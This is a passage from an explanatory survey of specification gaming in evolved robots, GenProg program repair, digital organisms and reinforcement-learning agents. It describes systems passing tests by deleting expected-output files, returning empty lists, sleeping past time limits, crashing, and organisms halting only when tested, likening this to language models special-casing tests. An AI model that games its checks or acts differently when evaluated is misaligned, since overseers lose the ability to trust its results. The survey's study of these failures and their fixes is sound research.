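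Ecarlat and colleagues wanted controllers that would move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution it has found for each combination of features the researchers choose. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the robot's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to only push the box clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found a fast sweeping movement that hit the box so that it forced the fingers open and ended up firmly in the gripper. The arm could then carry it to a wide range of positions.

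Lehman and colleagues say this undermined the experimenters' intent. It did if the aim was to find out what the arm could do without grasping, but the robot succeeded if the aim was to keep moving the box despite a broken gripper. The score correctly recorded where the box went, so no feedback about the box was missing. On a physical robot, a designer might also care about wear on the fingers, which box positions do not measure.

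Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) evolved neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in midair. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they found that they had accidentally disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly moved its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this until it reached the target.

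Lehman and colleagues note that the researchers were not looking for this solution, but the arm did what they had asked. The mistake was in the simulator. Because the arm still reached its targets, slower evolution was the only clue that the motor was broken.

Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot to adapt quickly to damage, such as a broken leg. They first used MAP-Elites in simulation to build a large collection of gaits. They sorted the gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest for each combination. They assumed no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but MAP-Elites found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

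The rule counted contact by the feet but not by the elbows, so the robot satisfied it exactly. The researchers also ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial, to focus on the settled gait and not the starting position. Sims had removed an exploit by excluding the start of a trial for a similar reason, but here the exclusion helped make a supposedly impossible result possible.

Lehman and colleagues class elbow walking as a valid solution. This seems right, because the collection was supposed to include unusual ways of moving that might help after damage. The gait would be misleading only if someone took "no foot contact" to mean "no use of the legs". Elbows are part of the legs, so the gait could help a robot if all six feet were damaged, but probably not if all six legs stopped working.

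### Body design by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also change an agent's body. In 2018, David Ha used an algorithm to learn the leg dimensions of simulated walkers together with their policies. The algorithm tried many combinations of body and policy and shifted its later attempts towards those that earned more reward. In the main experiments, it could change each dimension by up to 75 percent.

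Within these limits, the results were mostly what a designer would want. A four-legged agent raised its average score from 3,447 to 5,789, mainly with longer, thinner legs. A two-legged walker learned a difficult obstacle course in 30 percent of the time it took with the original body.

When Ha removed the limits, the algorithm usually gave the walker longer rear legs early in training, so that it could tumble further along the course. A different way of scaling the legs made very large changes easier and led to an extremely tall walker that completed the course by falling over and landing at the exit. The task rewarded progress whether or not the agent walked, so this was much the same exploit that Sims had found with an evolutionary algorithm.

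Ha dealt with this problem by restricting the body. This requires a reasonable design to start from and rules out any good designs beyond the limits. Rewarding smaller bodies is a more direct way to discourage large ones. When Ha added a bonus for smaller legs, the walker on the easier course ended up with only 8 percent of the original leg area and still scored 323, compared with 347 for the original body.

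Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022) observe in *The Introspective Agent* that studies such as Ha's let agents adapt how they act but not how they perceive. Ha reports, however, that the front legs of his obstacle-course walker also helped it detect obstacles, so the separation isn't complete. Pratt and colleagues simulated a predator and varied its speed, vision and ability to plan ahead. Better planning barely changed the number of prey caught when the predator could see only a short distance, but doubled it when the predator could see the whole arena. Changing an agent's body or senses can therefore change which behaviours, presumably including exploits, are worth learning.

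Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Morphology Evolution*, evolved bodies without giving them any task. They reasoned that a good body can reach many different states and does so predictably. They applied random movements to each body's joints and trained a classifier to work out, from where the body ended up, which movement each joint had made. The fitness function was

k^λ (log n + q)

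where k is the number of joints, n is the number of possible movements per joint, and q is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct movement. The value of q is 0 for perfect prediction and falls as the body becomes less predictable. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much extra joints are worth.

Suppose n is 4, as in their walking experiments. A body with 4 joints and a q of −0.3 is fairly predictable, and one with 12 joints and a q of −0.9 is much less so. (These values of k and q are illustrative.) If λ is 1, the first scores about 4.3 and the second about 5.8, so the less predictable body wins. If λ is 0.5, they score about 2.2 and 1.7, so the more predictable body wins.

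Hejna and colleagues got worse bodies when they set the exponent λ to 1 in a two-dimensional walking environment. They explain that a body could score highly just by adding joints, even though this made it hard to control. The score also included predictability, but adding joints could raise the score more than the loss of predictability lowered it. An exponent below 1 reduces the reward for adding joints.

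Their fitness function had another gap that λ does not address. It used short trials with a fixed set of movements, so it was unlikely to favour bodies that could handle objects far from the starting point. The score also gives no information about how well a body could deal with parts of the environment that none of the random movements can affect.

### Whether evolvable bodies make exploits more likely

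No controlled study appears to have compared how often fixed and evolvable bodies exploit a flawed score. Ha ran each experiment ten times with and without a learned body, and the learned bodies consistently scored higher. But a higher score can come from better walking or from an exploit, so these results do not show whether learned bodies exploit the score more often.

The strongest evidence for the claim comes from cases where the exploit depends on changing the body. In one of their environments, Hejna and colleagues kept the limb structure fixed, so every candidate had the same number of joints. The factor k^λ was then the same for all of them and could not affect their ranking. Adding joints could raise the score only where their number could change. Similarly, Ha's walker reached the exit by falling only after he relaxed the limits on its body, although he mentions this among things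 that did not work and does not say how many runs ended that way.

Evolution also finds exploits when the body is fixed. In a student paper, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, Riley (2015) measured how far a simulated biped travelled by tracking a point at a chosen height on its body. If the robot falls flat, that point moves forward by roughly its height above the ground, so a higher point makes falling more rewarding. Riley could adjust this reward by moving the point, whereas in Sims's experiment mutations could increase it by making the body taller. In the video game NERO, evolution changed the robots' behaviour but not their shape. They still evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them walk up walls they were supposed to go round.

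A search that varies both body and controller has more exploits available, but it won't necessarily find one more often. It also has more possibilities to explore, and the right body can make the intended behaviour easier to learn, as it did on Ha's obstacle course. Whether varying the body makes exploits more common probably depends on the score. If a body can score higher just by growing taller or adding joints, small mutations lead straight to the exploit. An exploit that needs an unusual body and a precisely timed movement may be much harder to find.

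To settle the question, researchers could run both kinds of search with the same score, simulator and number of trials, using several fixed bodies so that the result did not depend on one design. People who did not know which kind of search had produced each behaviour would also need to watch for exploits, since the scores alone would not reveal them.

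## Evolved programs that sleep, delete their targets or stop replicating

Evolution can also rewrite ordinary software. In automated program repair, an algorithm searches for a change that removes a fault from a program. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced one such system, GenProg, which evolves changes to a program until it passes a set of tests.

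At least one of the tests fails at the start because of the bug. The others pass, and they record behaviour that the repair should preserve. Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer (2013), in *Current challenges in automatic software repair*, describe how the search works. Each candidate is a patch, a short list of edits that delete, insert or replace statements. Any inserted code comes from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg applies the patch, runs the tests and computes

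fitness = a × (original passes that still pass) + b × (original failures that now pass)

where b is usually larger than a, to favour patches that deal with the bug. A program that doesn't compile scores zero. GenProg mutates and recombines the patches with high scores, and stops when one passes every test or when time runs out.

Behaviour that no test checks has no effect on the score. In one of its first trials, GenProg had to repair a small web server with a security hole in the code that handled POST requests, which send data to the server. Five tests checked normal behaviour, such as fetching a page. According to the slides for Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. After the researchers added a sixth test, it produced a good repair.

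Such patches are more likely when many candidates get the same test score. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) points out that when only one test reveals the bug, there may be no score between the original program's and a full repair's. According to the lecture slides *Automated Program Repair*, about 99 percent of candidates have identical test results. The score then gives the search little guidance, and GenProg accepts the first patch that passes every test, even if it does so by deleting a feature.

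### Returning an empty list

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests.

A list is in order if no number is larger than the one after it. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so it counts as being in order. The program received no feedback on whether its output contained the numbers it had been given.

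Checking the output's length as well would not have been enough, because for the input 3, 1, 2, the output 0, 0, 0 has the right length and is in order. A complete test must also check that each number appears as often in the output as in the input. Weimer reports that more tests led to a better repair but does not list them.

### Deleting the correct output

A test can also compare a program's output with the correct output stored in a file. Such a test would have caught the empty list. In a different set of experiments, however, GenProg produced a program that deleted the files holding the correct output.

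Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function was written so that, with those files missing, it gave every program in the population a perfect score.

The test function was supposed to measure the distance between a program's output and the correct output. It didn't check whether the correct output still existed, and treated the distance as zero when that output was gone.

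A program that returns an empty list raises only its own score, but the deletion changed the test for every program. The others then scored just as well without deleting anything, so the program responsible gained no lasting advantage, and selection no longer favored good patches over bad ones.

Researchers can take two simple precautions. They can make the test function treat a missing file as an error, and they can either restore the correct output before each run or keep it where candidates cannot change it. Running candidates in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, protects the real computer but not any test files stored inside the virtual machine.

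There is little published evidence for this case. Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010), but that paper does not mention the deletion. Weimer's slides describe it and add that the program output nothing. The slides are five years older than the collection, which makes a later embellishment less likely, but the two accounts are not independent because Weimer also co-wrote the collection. Only the collection reports that the whole population received perfect scores.

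### Sleeping through the time limit

A random edit can easily create an infinite loop, so a repair system needs a way to stop runaway programs. In one project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and the repair system, GenProg, then produced programs that slept forever.

Processor time is the time a processor spends working on a program. Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, is all the time that passes after the program starts. The two are nearly equal for a program that calculates without pause. A program that sleeps has the operating system suspend it, so its elapsed time keeps growing while its processor time does not. This is a case of stopped measurement caused by the program itself.

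The table shows what happens on a single test with a processor-time limit of 8 seconds, and then with an elapsed-time limit of 8 seconds added. The times are illustrative.

| Program | Elapsed time if left alone | Processor time if left alone | Test result, processor limit only | Test result, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes correctly | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | Pass | Pass |
| Loops forever | Unlimited | Unlimited | Stopped at 8 s, fail | Stopped at 8 s, fail |
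| Sleeps forever | Unlimited | About 0 s | Never stopped, no result | Stopped at 8 s, fail |
| Waits 10 s for a network reply, then finishes correctly | 10 s | 0.1 s | Pass | Stopped at 8 s, fail |

Measuring elapsed time removes the exploit, as long as a program stopped by the time limit fails the test. But Weimer warns about tests that pass unless some forbidden text appears in the output. A program that sleeps for 8 seconds and is then shut down has printed nothing, so it would pass such a test.

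Avoiding the processor limit by sleeping does not in itself raise a program's fitness, and a test that never ends would only stall the search. For sleeping to spread, the scoring must have given credit to programs that had not finished. Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues explain how the tests scored the sleeping programs or what share of the population they made up.

Limiting elapsed time can make a run slow, because a sleeping program can use up the whole limit. Schulte and colleagues set a limit of eight seconds in their own experiments, though they said this was because the tools for turning mutated code into a runnable program often stalled. They evolved 40 programs at a time for at most 10 generations, typically with six tests per program. If the limit applied to each test separately, a program that slept through all six would take 48 seconds. If all 400 candidates did this and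 the tests ran one after another, the run would take 5 hours and 20 minutes. At 0.1 seconds per test, it would take 4 minutes.

Running tests in parallel shortens the wait, and so does abandoning a candidate at its first failed test, as a later version of GenProg did. But stopping at the first failure means the search can't give candidates partial scores based on how many tests they would pass.

The last row of the table shows the other drawback of limiting elapsed time. The limit rejects correct programs that have to wait for something, and it may reject others when the computer is busy. Processor time depends much less on what else the computer is doing, which is a good reason to limit it. Keeping both limits, with a longer one for elapsed time, reduces wrong rejections but means waiting longer for each sleeping program.

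Forbidding the sleep instruction would be easier, but a program can also stay idle by waiting for input that never arrives. Lehman and colleagues say the researchers eventually overcame all three exploits by changing the fitness function or disallowing certain behaviours, but do not say which change stopped the sleeping programs.

The collection cites Weimer's 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, for both this case and the empty list. The printed version consists of an abstract and references, and mentions only that the talk may cover mistakes made with GenProg. The slides record both exploits in a line or two each.

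### Testing the tests

Weimer suggests screening any test for program repair by asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. The sorting tests fail this screening because a program that outputs nothing passes them. Asking the same question about a program that only sleeps would have exposed the weakness of the processor limit.

The question about crashes comes from another GenProg exploit. The test system for the PHP programming language and the code connecting it to GenProg used different meanings for the exit code, the number that reports how a program ended. A crash was so counted as a pass, and GenProg produced a patch that made the program crash every time.

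GenProg also created programs that did damage. Some used so much memory that the operating system shut down random programs, including GenProg itself, to free some. Others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, which provided the computers, warned them that they looked like spammers. Nothing suggests that these behaviors raised a score, so they are side effects of running randomly altered code, not specification gaming.

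Evaluations of whole sets of patches show better than these anecdotes how often a patch that passes its tests is wrong. Le Goues and colleagues inspected the patches for an early set of 16 bugs by hand and judged them acceptable, though they noted that programs tended to lose some of their functions when the tests were weak. In a larger evaluation, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

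*Dynamic Analysis can be Improved with Automatic Test Suite Refactoring* (2015) cites a later re-examination that found only 2 of 55 GenProg patches correct. It attributes the other 53 to weak tests and problems in how the experiments were run, without separating the two, so the figure does not measure the rate of specification gaming. It is still strong evidence that passing the tests was a poor indicator of whether GenProg had repaired the program.

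### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

GenProg's programs had to pass their tests to score well, but digital organisms in an experiment by Charles Ofria survived a test by doing nothing. The account of what went wrong comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, who include Ofria. They cite a 2001 paper for the research behind it.

The organisms were self-replicating programs. Those that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks from robustness against harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent any mutation from raising an organism's replication rate.

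After every mutation, the system paused and ran the new organism in a test environment separate from the population to measure how fast it replicated. It eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. An organism that stopped replicating was not faster than its parent, so it survived the test. It then replicated faster than before when it was back in the population, where the inputs were different.

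The rule eliminated a mutant only if its replication rate in the test was too high. The mutant's number of offspring then depended on its replication rate in the population, which nobody was measuring. The rule would have worked if the two rates had always been equal, but they could differ because the inputs in the test differed from those in the population.

Selection can produce this behavior without any intention to deceive. Suppose a mutation makes an organism halt whenever it receives one of the test inputs. The organism scores zero in the test, so the system keeps it. If those inputs are rare in the population, halting has almost no effect on its replication there. A descendant that gains a mutation for faster replication also scores zero and stays, while the system eliminates any organism that gains the same improvement without the halting code. After enough generations, most of the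 remaining fast organisms halt when tested.

Lehman and colleagues do not report the order of the mutations. They describe the organisms as "playing dead" in front of a predator, but the organisms did not need to recognize that they were being tested. For the behavior to evolve, the test conditions only had to differ from the conditions outside the test in a way that the organisms' code could respond to. Such a difference also exists when a language model special-cases its tests.

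Ofria first changed the test inputs to match the random ones that organisms received in the population. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of skipping it during the test and surviving.

Performing the task half the time could benefit an organism's lineage because the test reduces its expected size only once, while the gains from faster replication accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that this behavior makes the lineage grow 1.5 times as fast as the others in each generation. The test halves the expected number of survivors at the start, so after one generation the lineage is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times the size it would have been without the mutation. After two generations the ratio is about 1.13, and it keeps growing. This assumes no further mutations, each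 of which would trigger another test.

Eliminating mutants that replicated too slowly in the test would have caught the ones that halted, but it would also have removed many of the organisms with harmful mutations, whose effects Ofria wanted to study.

The successful repair tracked replication rates along each organism's lineage, in the environment where the organisms lived. The system eliminated in real time any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Halting in a separate test or performing tasks at random no longer helped, because fast replication itself now led to elimination.

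## Reinforcement-learning agents that stall, stop or press against a wall

Ofria's organisms did nothing during a test and replicated quickly afterwards. A reinforcement-learning agent can earn the most reward by achieving nothing for a whole episode if its reward function penalizes wasted moves less than useful ones.

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, an agent in a grid world starts beside a wall and must choose a direction at every step. It loses 1 point for each successful move and none for a move into the wall, which leaves it where it is. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

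If the goal is d moves away, the agent pays 1 point on each of d steps and collects 10 on the last. Its return is

G(d) = −(1 − 0.9^d)/0.1 + 10 · 0.9^(d−1)

where the first term is the sum of the discounted costs. This simplifies to 19 · 0.9^(d−1) − 10. An agent that presses against the wall for ever has a return of 0. If blocked moves also cost 1 point, pressing for ever costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10.

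| Moves to the goal | Return for walking there | Best policy if blocked moves are free | Best policy if blocked moves cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | Walk | Walk |
| 4 | 3.85 | Walk | Walk |
| 7 | 0.10 | Walk | Walk |
| 8 | −0.91 | Press the wall | Walk |
| 12 | −4.04 | Press the wall | Walk |
| 20 | −7.43 | Press the wall | Walk |

At distances of eight moves or more, pressing the wall is the optimal policy, so more training will not get the agent to leave. With a penalty of 1 for each blocked move, walking is better at every distance, because its return is 19 · 0.9^(d−1) − 10, which is always above the −10 from pressing the wall.

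Whether this is specification gaming depends on why the designer penalized each move. If the penalty reflects battery use and the goal is worth only 10 points to the designer, an agent that ignores distant goals is behaving as intended. If the designer added the penalty to get the agent to the goal faster, it has had the opposite effect. Raising the reward for the goal would also help, but the amount needed depends on the distance. A reward of 12 points is enough when the goal is eight moves away, but at 20 moves it must be more than 65.

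An agent that is still learning may also press against the wall when the goal is closer. With the goal four moves away, an agent that walks straight there gets 3.85, but one that wanders and takes 12 moves gets −4.04. From the wandering agent's experience, pressing against the wall appears better, so it may stop exploring before it finds the short route.

Evolution could reach the same behaviour without estimating any values. Suppose the fitness function is the agent's return over 20 steps. A controller that wanders throughout and misses the goal scores −8.78, while one that always outputs the direction of the wall scores 0. Unless some controller reaches the goal within seven moves, the controllers that press against the wall rank highest and fill the next generation. After that, a mutant that leaves the wall scores worse than its parent unless it immediately finds a complete short route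 to the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a recent collection of exploits, reports that evolution and reinforcement learning routinely find similar exploits.

### Agents that get stuck and agents that use the wall

Few, if any, published reports appear to describe agents that learned to stay against a wall because blocked moves carried no penalty. One likely reason is that many tasks penalize time instead of movement. In one of the grid worlds in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), the agent loses 1 point at every time step, so a blocked move is penalized as much as any other. Researchers may also correct the fault as soon as they notice it and never report it.

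Agents often get stuck for reasons other than a missing sense. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes mazes in which dead ends lie close to the goal. The robots have six rangefinders that detect the walls, but when fitness depends on the distance to the goal, evolution often converges on robots that get stuck in a dead end.

*Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) put a walled trap in front of a simulated humanoid that earned reward for moving forwards. An evolution strategy, which improves one network by testing many slightly altered copies, led the humanoid into the trap in every run. A version that put more weight on new behaviour whenever progress stalled eventually got the humanoid out. In a similar trap in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020), a stuck humanoid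 still scored about 3,000, so a variant that turned aside and fell over would probably have scored lower.

The score in these cases does reflect the wall, since progress stops there. The agent stays stuck because nearly every small change to its policy scores worse than staying put. A collision penalty would not help it find the way round, but better exploration can.

Collisions carried no penalty in some driving and navigation tasks, but the agents used the walls to keep moving. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes training cars in a racing game with a reward for progress along the course. Without a penalty for touching walls, the cars took sharp curves without braking and scraped along the wall. A human driver would want to avoid that, but a collision reduced the cars' reward only by slowing them down.

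A similar problem affected Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) reports that an agent that moved into an obstacle slid along it instead of stopping. The simulator measured the straight line between the agent's positions before and after each step, not the path it slid along. Agents learned to exploit this by taking routes that appeared to pass through walls. The paper identifies sliding as one reason that scores in simulation were a poor guide to performance on a real robot.

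*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) explains that video game engines commonly use sliding to make control smoother for human players, and that several other research simulators enabled it by default. On a real robot, a bump sensor stops the motors on contact, and policies that rely on sliding fail badly. The fix was to switch sliding off. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) calls this common practice, but the simulator still allowed sliding by default, and one of the published methods the paper examined had apparently kept that default.

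Turning off sliding removes the benefit of a collision but adds no penalty. A success measure based only on where the agent stops still does not count collisions along the way. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) therefore records contact separately from success for six agents that follow spoken-style instructions through buildings. It counts a contact whenever the simulator shortens a move the agent commanded.

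### Collision penalties and timid agents

The standard fix is to deduct points for collisions. This worked in the constructed example because the agent had to keep moving. If it could also stand still without penalty, standing still would return 0 however large the collision penalty was, and the agent would again give up on goals eight or more moves away. Deducting points for every time step, including those spent standing still, would prevent both pressing against the wall and standing still.

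A collision penalty can also make the agent give up sooner. Suppose the agent can stand still without penalty, and each move has a 10 percent chance of scraping an obstacle, which loses the agent 5 points but does not slow it down. The average loss per move rises from 1 point to 1.5, and standing still becomes better when the goal is at least six moves away, rather than eight. A beginner that scrapes something on half its moves loses an average of 3.5 points per move, so standing still is better from three moves on.

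When the Gran Turismo researchers tried a fixed penalty for wall contact, the cars either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact, depending on the size of the penalty. Presumably, a small penalty was less than the reward gained from a faster corner, and a large one outweighed the reward for the progress that an unskilled driver could make.

They solved this by making the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, and so to its kinetic energy:

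reward = progress − c · |v|² while touching a wall

Here v is the car's velocity and c sets the size of the penalty. Touching a wall at 180 km/h incurs 100 times the penalty of touching it at 18 km/h. Early in training, the agent can therefore drive slowly round the track at little risk, and the reward for progress encourages it to speed up as it improves. A car that has stopped against a wall receives no penalty, but it misses the reward for progress, so it still has an incentive to move.

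Later Gran Turismo projects kept a penalty that depends on speed. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the same formula to stop the policy from saving time by hitting walls. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) multiplied speed by contact time to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly.

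Fixed penalties do not always make agents timid. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) used a fixed penalty for any contact with another car, along with a penalty based on the difference in speed. The agent also earned reward for overtaking, which a stationary car cannot do.

Another option is to allow a limited number of collisions. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) switched sliding off, gave the robot 200 steps to reach its goal and treated an episode as a failure if the robot collided more than 40 times. The first 40 collisions carry no penalty of their own. If a task with such a limit also penalised every step but not failure, an agent could hit the wall repeatedly just to end the episode.

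### What happens after the last step

Once an episode ends in an absorbing state, training counts all later rewards as zero. This differs from the case where rewards exist but the agent does not observe them. Ending an episode early therefore increases the agent's total reward if every remaining step would have given a negative reward, and reduces it if every step would have given a positive one.

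In the constructed example, suppose that the agent loses 1 point for a blocked move and cannot stand still, and that a pit one move from the start ends the episode with no extra penalty. Jumping in loses the agent 1 point and nothing afterwards. Reaching a goal eight moves away is still slightly better, with a return of −0.91. If the goal is nine moves away, the return falls to −1.82, so the same penalty that drove the agent away from the wall makes it jump into the pit.

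If the agent kept losing 1 point per step after falling into the pit, it would lose another 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9 points. A one-off penalty of 9 for the pit has the same effect. Jumping in then returns −10, which is worse than the return from reaching any goal.

A bonus for each step has the opposite effect. Several standard tasks with simulated walking robots give a survival bonus for every step before the robot falls over, which ends the episode. Ending it there saves computing time. *AI Finds A Way* adds that it keeps the random flailing after a fall from obscuring which early steps were good.

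*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) calculates that the simulated humanoid earns 5,000 points in survival bonuses, minus a small penalty for effort, by standing still for 1,000 steps. A robot that walked for the whole episode would earn more, but one that tried to walk and fell after 200 steps would collect only 1,000 points in bonuses. The search often settled on standing still, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behaviour and the same fix with an evolutionary algorithm.

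Removing the bonus does not always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 and tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With a bonus of 5, the walker tended to stand still. With no bonus, it tended to fall forwards, which earns a little reward for speed before the episode ends, much as Sims's creatures gained from falling. The two earlier repairs used different search methods and a different body, so the best bonus probably has to be found separately for each task.

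### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

The same bias can arise when nobody sets a bonus or a penalty. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports it in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output D is between 0 and 1 and is higher for actions that look like the expert's. The agent earns more reward when D is higher.

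One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus. Another is log D, which is never positive, so it acts as a penalty for each step. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign, but early in training it is mostly negative because the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

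Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the positive reward with a task that has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The first move earns about 0.3, the last about 0.477, and moving back from state 2 to state 1 earns roughly nothing, because the expert never does it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes return

direct: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

with one detour: 0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

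An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move therefore outscores an exact copy of the expert. The direct route would score higher only if the first move earned less than about 0.01. If the rewards stayed the same, an agent that went back and forth forever would earn a return of about 15.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much the form of the reward matters by training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 for every action. Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. A constant positive reward was enough for it to learn to stay upright. Good results on such a task are therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned what the expert was doing.

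The bias was harmful when the task was to finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, or push one block next to another. With the positive reward and no special treatment of the absorbing state, the arm completely failed to imitate the expert, even with 600 demonstrations.

The fix adds the absorbing state, marked by an extra input, to the recorded data and lets the discriminator learn a reward for it. Reaching the end becomes valuable if the experts finish quickly, but not if they keep going. With this change, the arm quickly learned both tasks from human demonstrations.

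The repair represents every absorbing state in the same way, so the learned reward for that state is the same whether the agent has finished a task or fallen over. Any difference in reward between the two outcomes has to come from the steps leading up to it. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a practical drawback: the method turns a task of limited length into an endless one, and programmers have to add the extra states to each environment.

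### Time limits

When a time limit cuts off an episode, the robot may be mid-stride and able to continue. Pardo and colleagues say that treating such a stop as a real ending is a common mistake.

The mistake matters because many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means that they use one estimate to improve another. For a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the target for the value of the previous state is

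r at a real ending

r + γv(s′) otherwise

where v(s′) is the current estimate of what s′ is worth. Treating the time limit as an ending drops the second term.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could stay upright forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, its position is worth 100 points. If training treats a time limit as the end of the task, the same position seems to be worth only 9.6 points ten steps before the limit. A robot that has no information about the time left is trained on both figures for the same position, and its estimate settles somewhere in between. For an agent that is stuck and losing 1 point per step, the error makes being stuck seem less bad than it is.

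The right fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, Pardo and colleagues give the agent the remaining time as an input. This significantly improved the performance and stability of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, in tests on 19 simulated control tasks. On Hopper with a limit of 300 steps, the agent with this input learned to leap forwards just before time ran out, to gain extra distance. Without the input and without discounting, the agent learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

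Standing still can also be the best choice. In another of their grid worlds, one goal was worth 50 points and another 20, and episodes lasted three steps. The agent lost 1 point for each move and nothing for staying in place. The agent whose input included the time remaining went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put.

The agent without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time, because its value estimates had spread to cells too far away. By the formula that Pardo and colleagues derive, the agent would value a cell four moves from the better goal at about 12 points, although it could not reach that goal from there in three steps and would lose points by trying.

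If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping when time runs out, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. With this method, the agent in the same grid world headed for the more rewarding goal from everywhere. A Hopper agent trained this way on short episodes (the paper gives their length as both 200 and 300 steps) learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

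They also built a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach only one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard PPO agent. When a length limit cuts off a language model's answer, developers likewise have to choose whether to treat the cutoff as an ending or an interruption.

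### A paused game of Tetris

A program can also avoid a bad ending by stopping the game before it ends. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. The program used search and had no policy that improved with training. It first looked through a short recording of Murphy's play for values in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tended to go up, such as the score or the level number. It then tried many sequences of button presses in an emulator and chose those that raised these values.

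In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points, so the program dropped pieces as soon as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

The program's measure of progress did not require the game to continue. In another game, Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames when it was in danger on its last life. Murphy suggests that a paused state probably looked like modest progress because some values, such as the position in the music, kept rising. Eventually one of the program's random sequences looked promising, and it unpaused and killed three monsters. Pausing helped there because a better move existed, whereas in Tetris any continuation would probably have lost the game.

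The paper appeared on 1 April in the proceedings of a humorous conference, but Murphy says the work is real, and he published the source code and videos. He was reluctant to ban the start button, which pauses the game, because he wanted a method that didn't need adjusting for each game. Counting progress only while the game was running would have removed the reward for pausing without banning the button.

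Murphy's program also tended to waste lives in games where the character reappears quickly. He explains that dying looked like a fast way to move to another part of the screen.

### Deaths that did not count in Qbert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained networks to play eight Atari games using an evolution strategy, not reinforcement learning, with the game's score as fitness. In one of the games, Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies give chase. One agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the first level. Instead, it repeatedly baited an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, dying each time but scoring points for killing the enemy.

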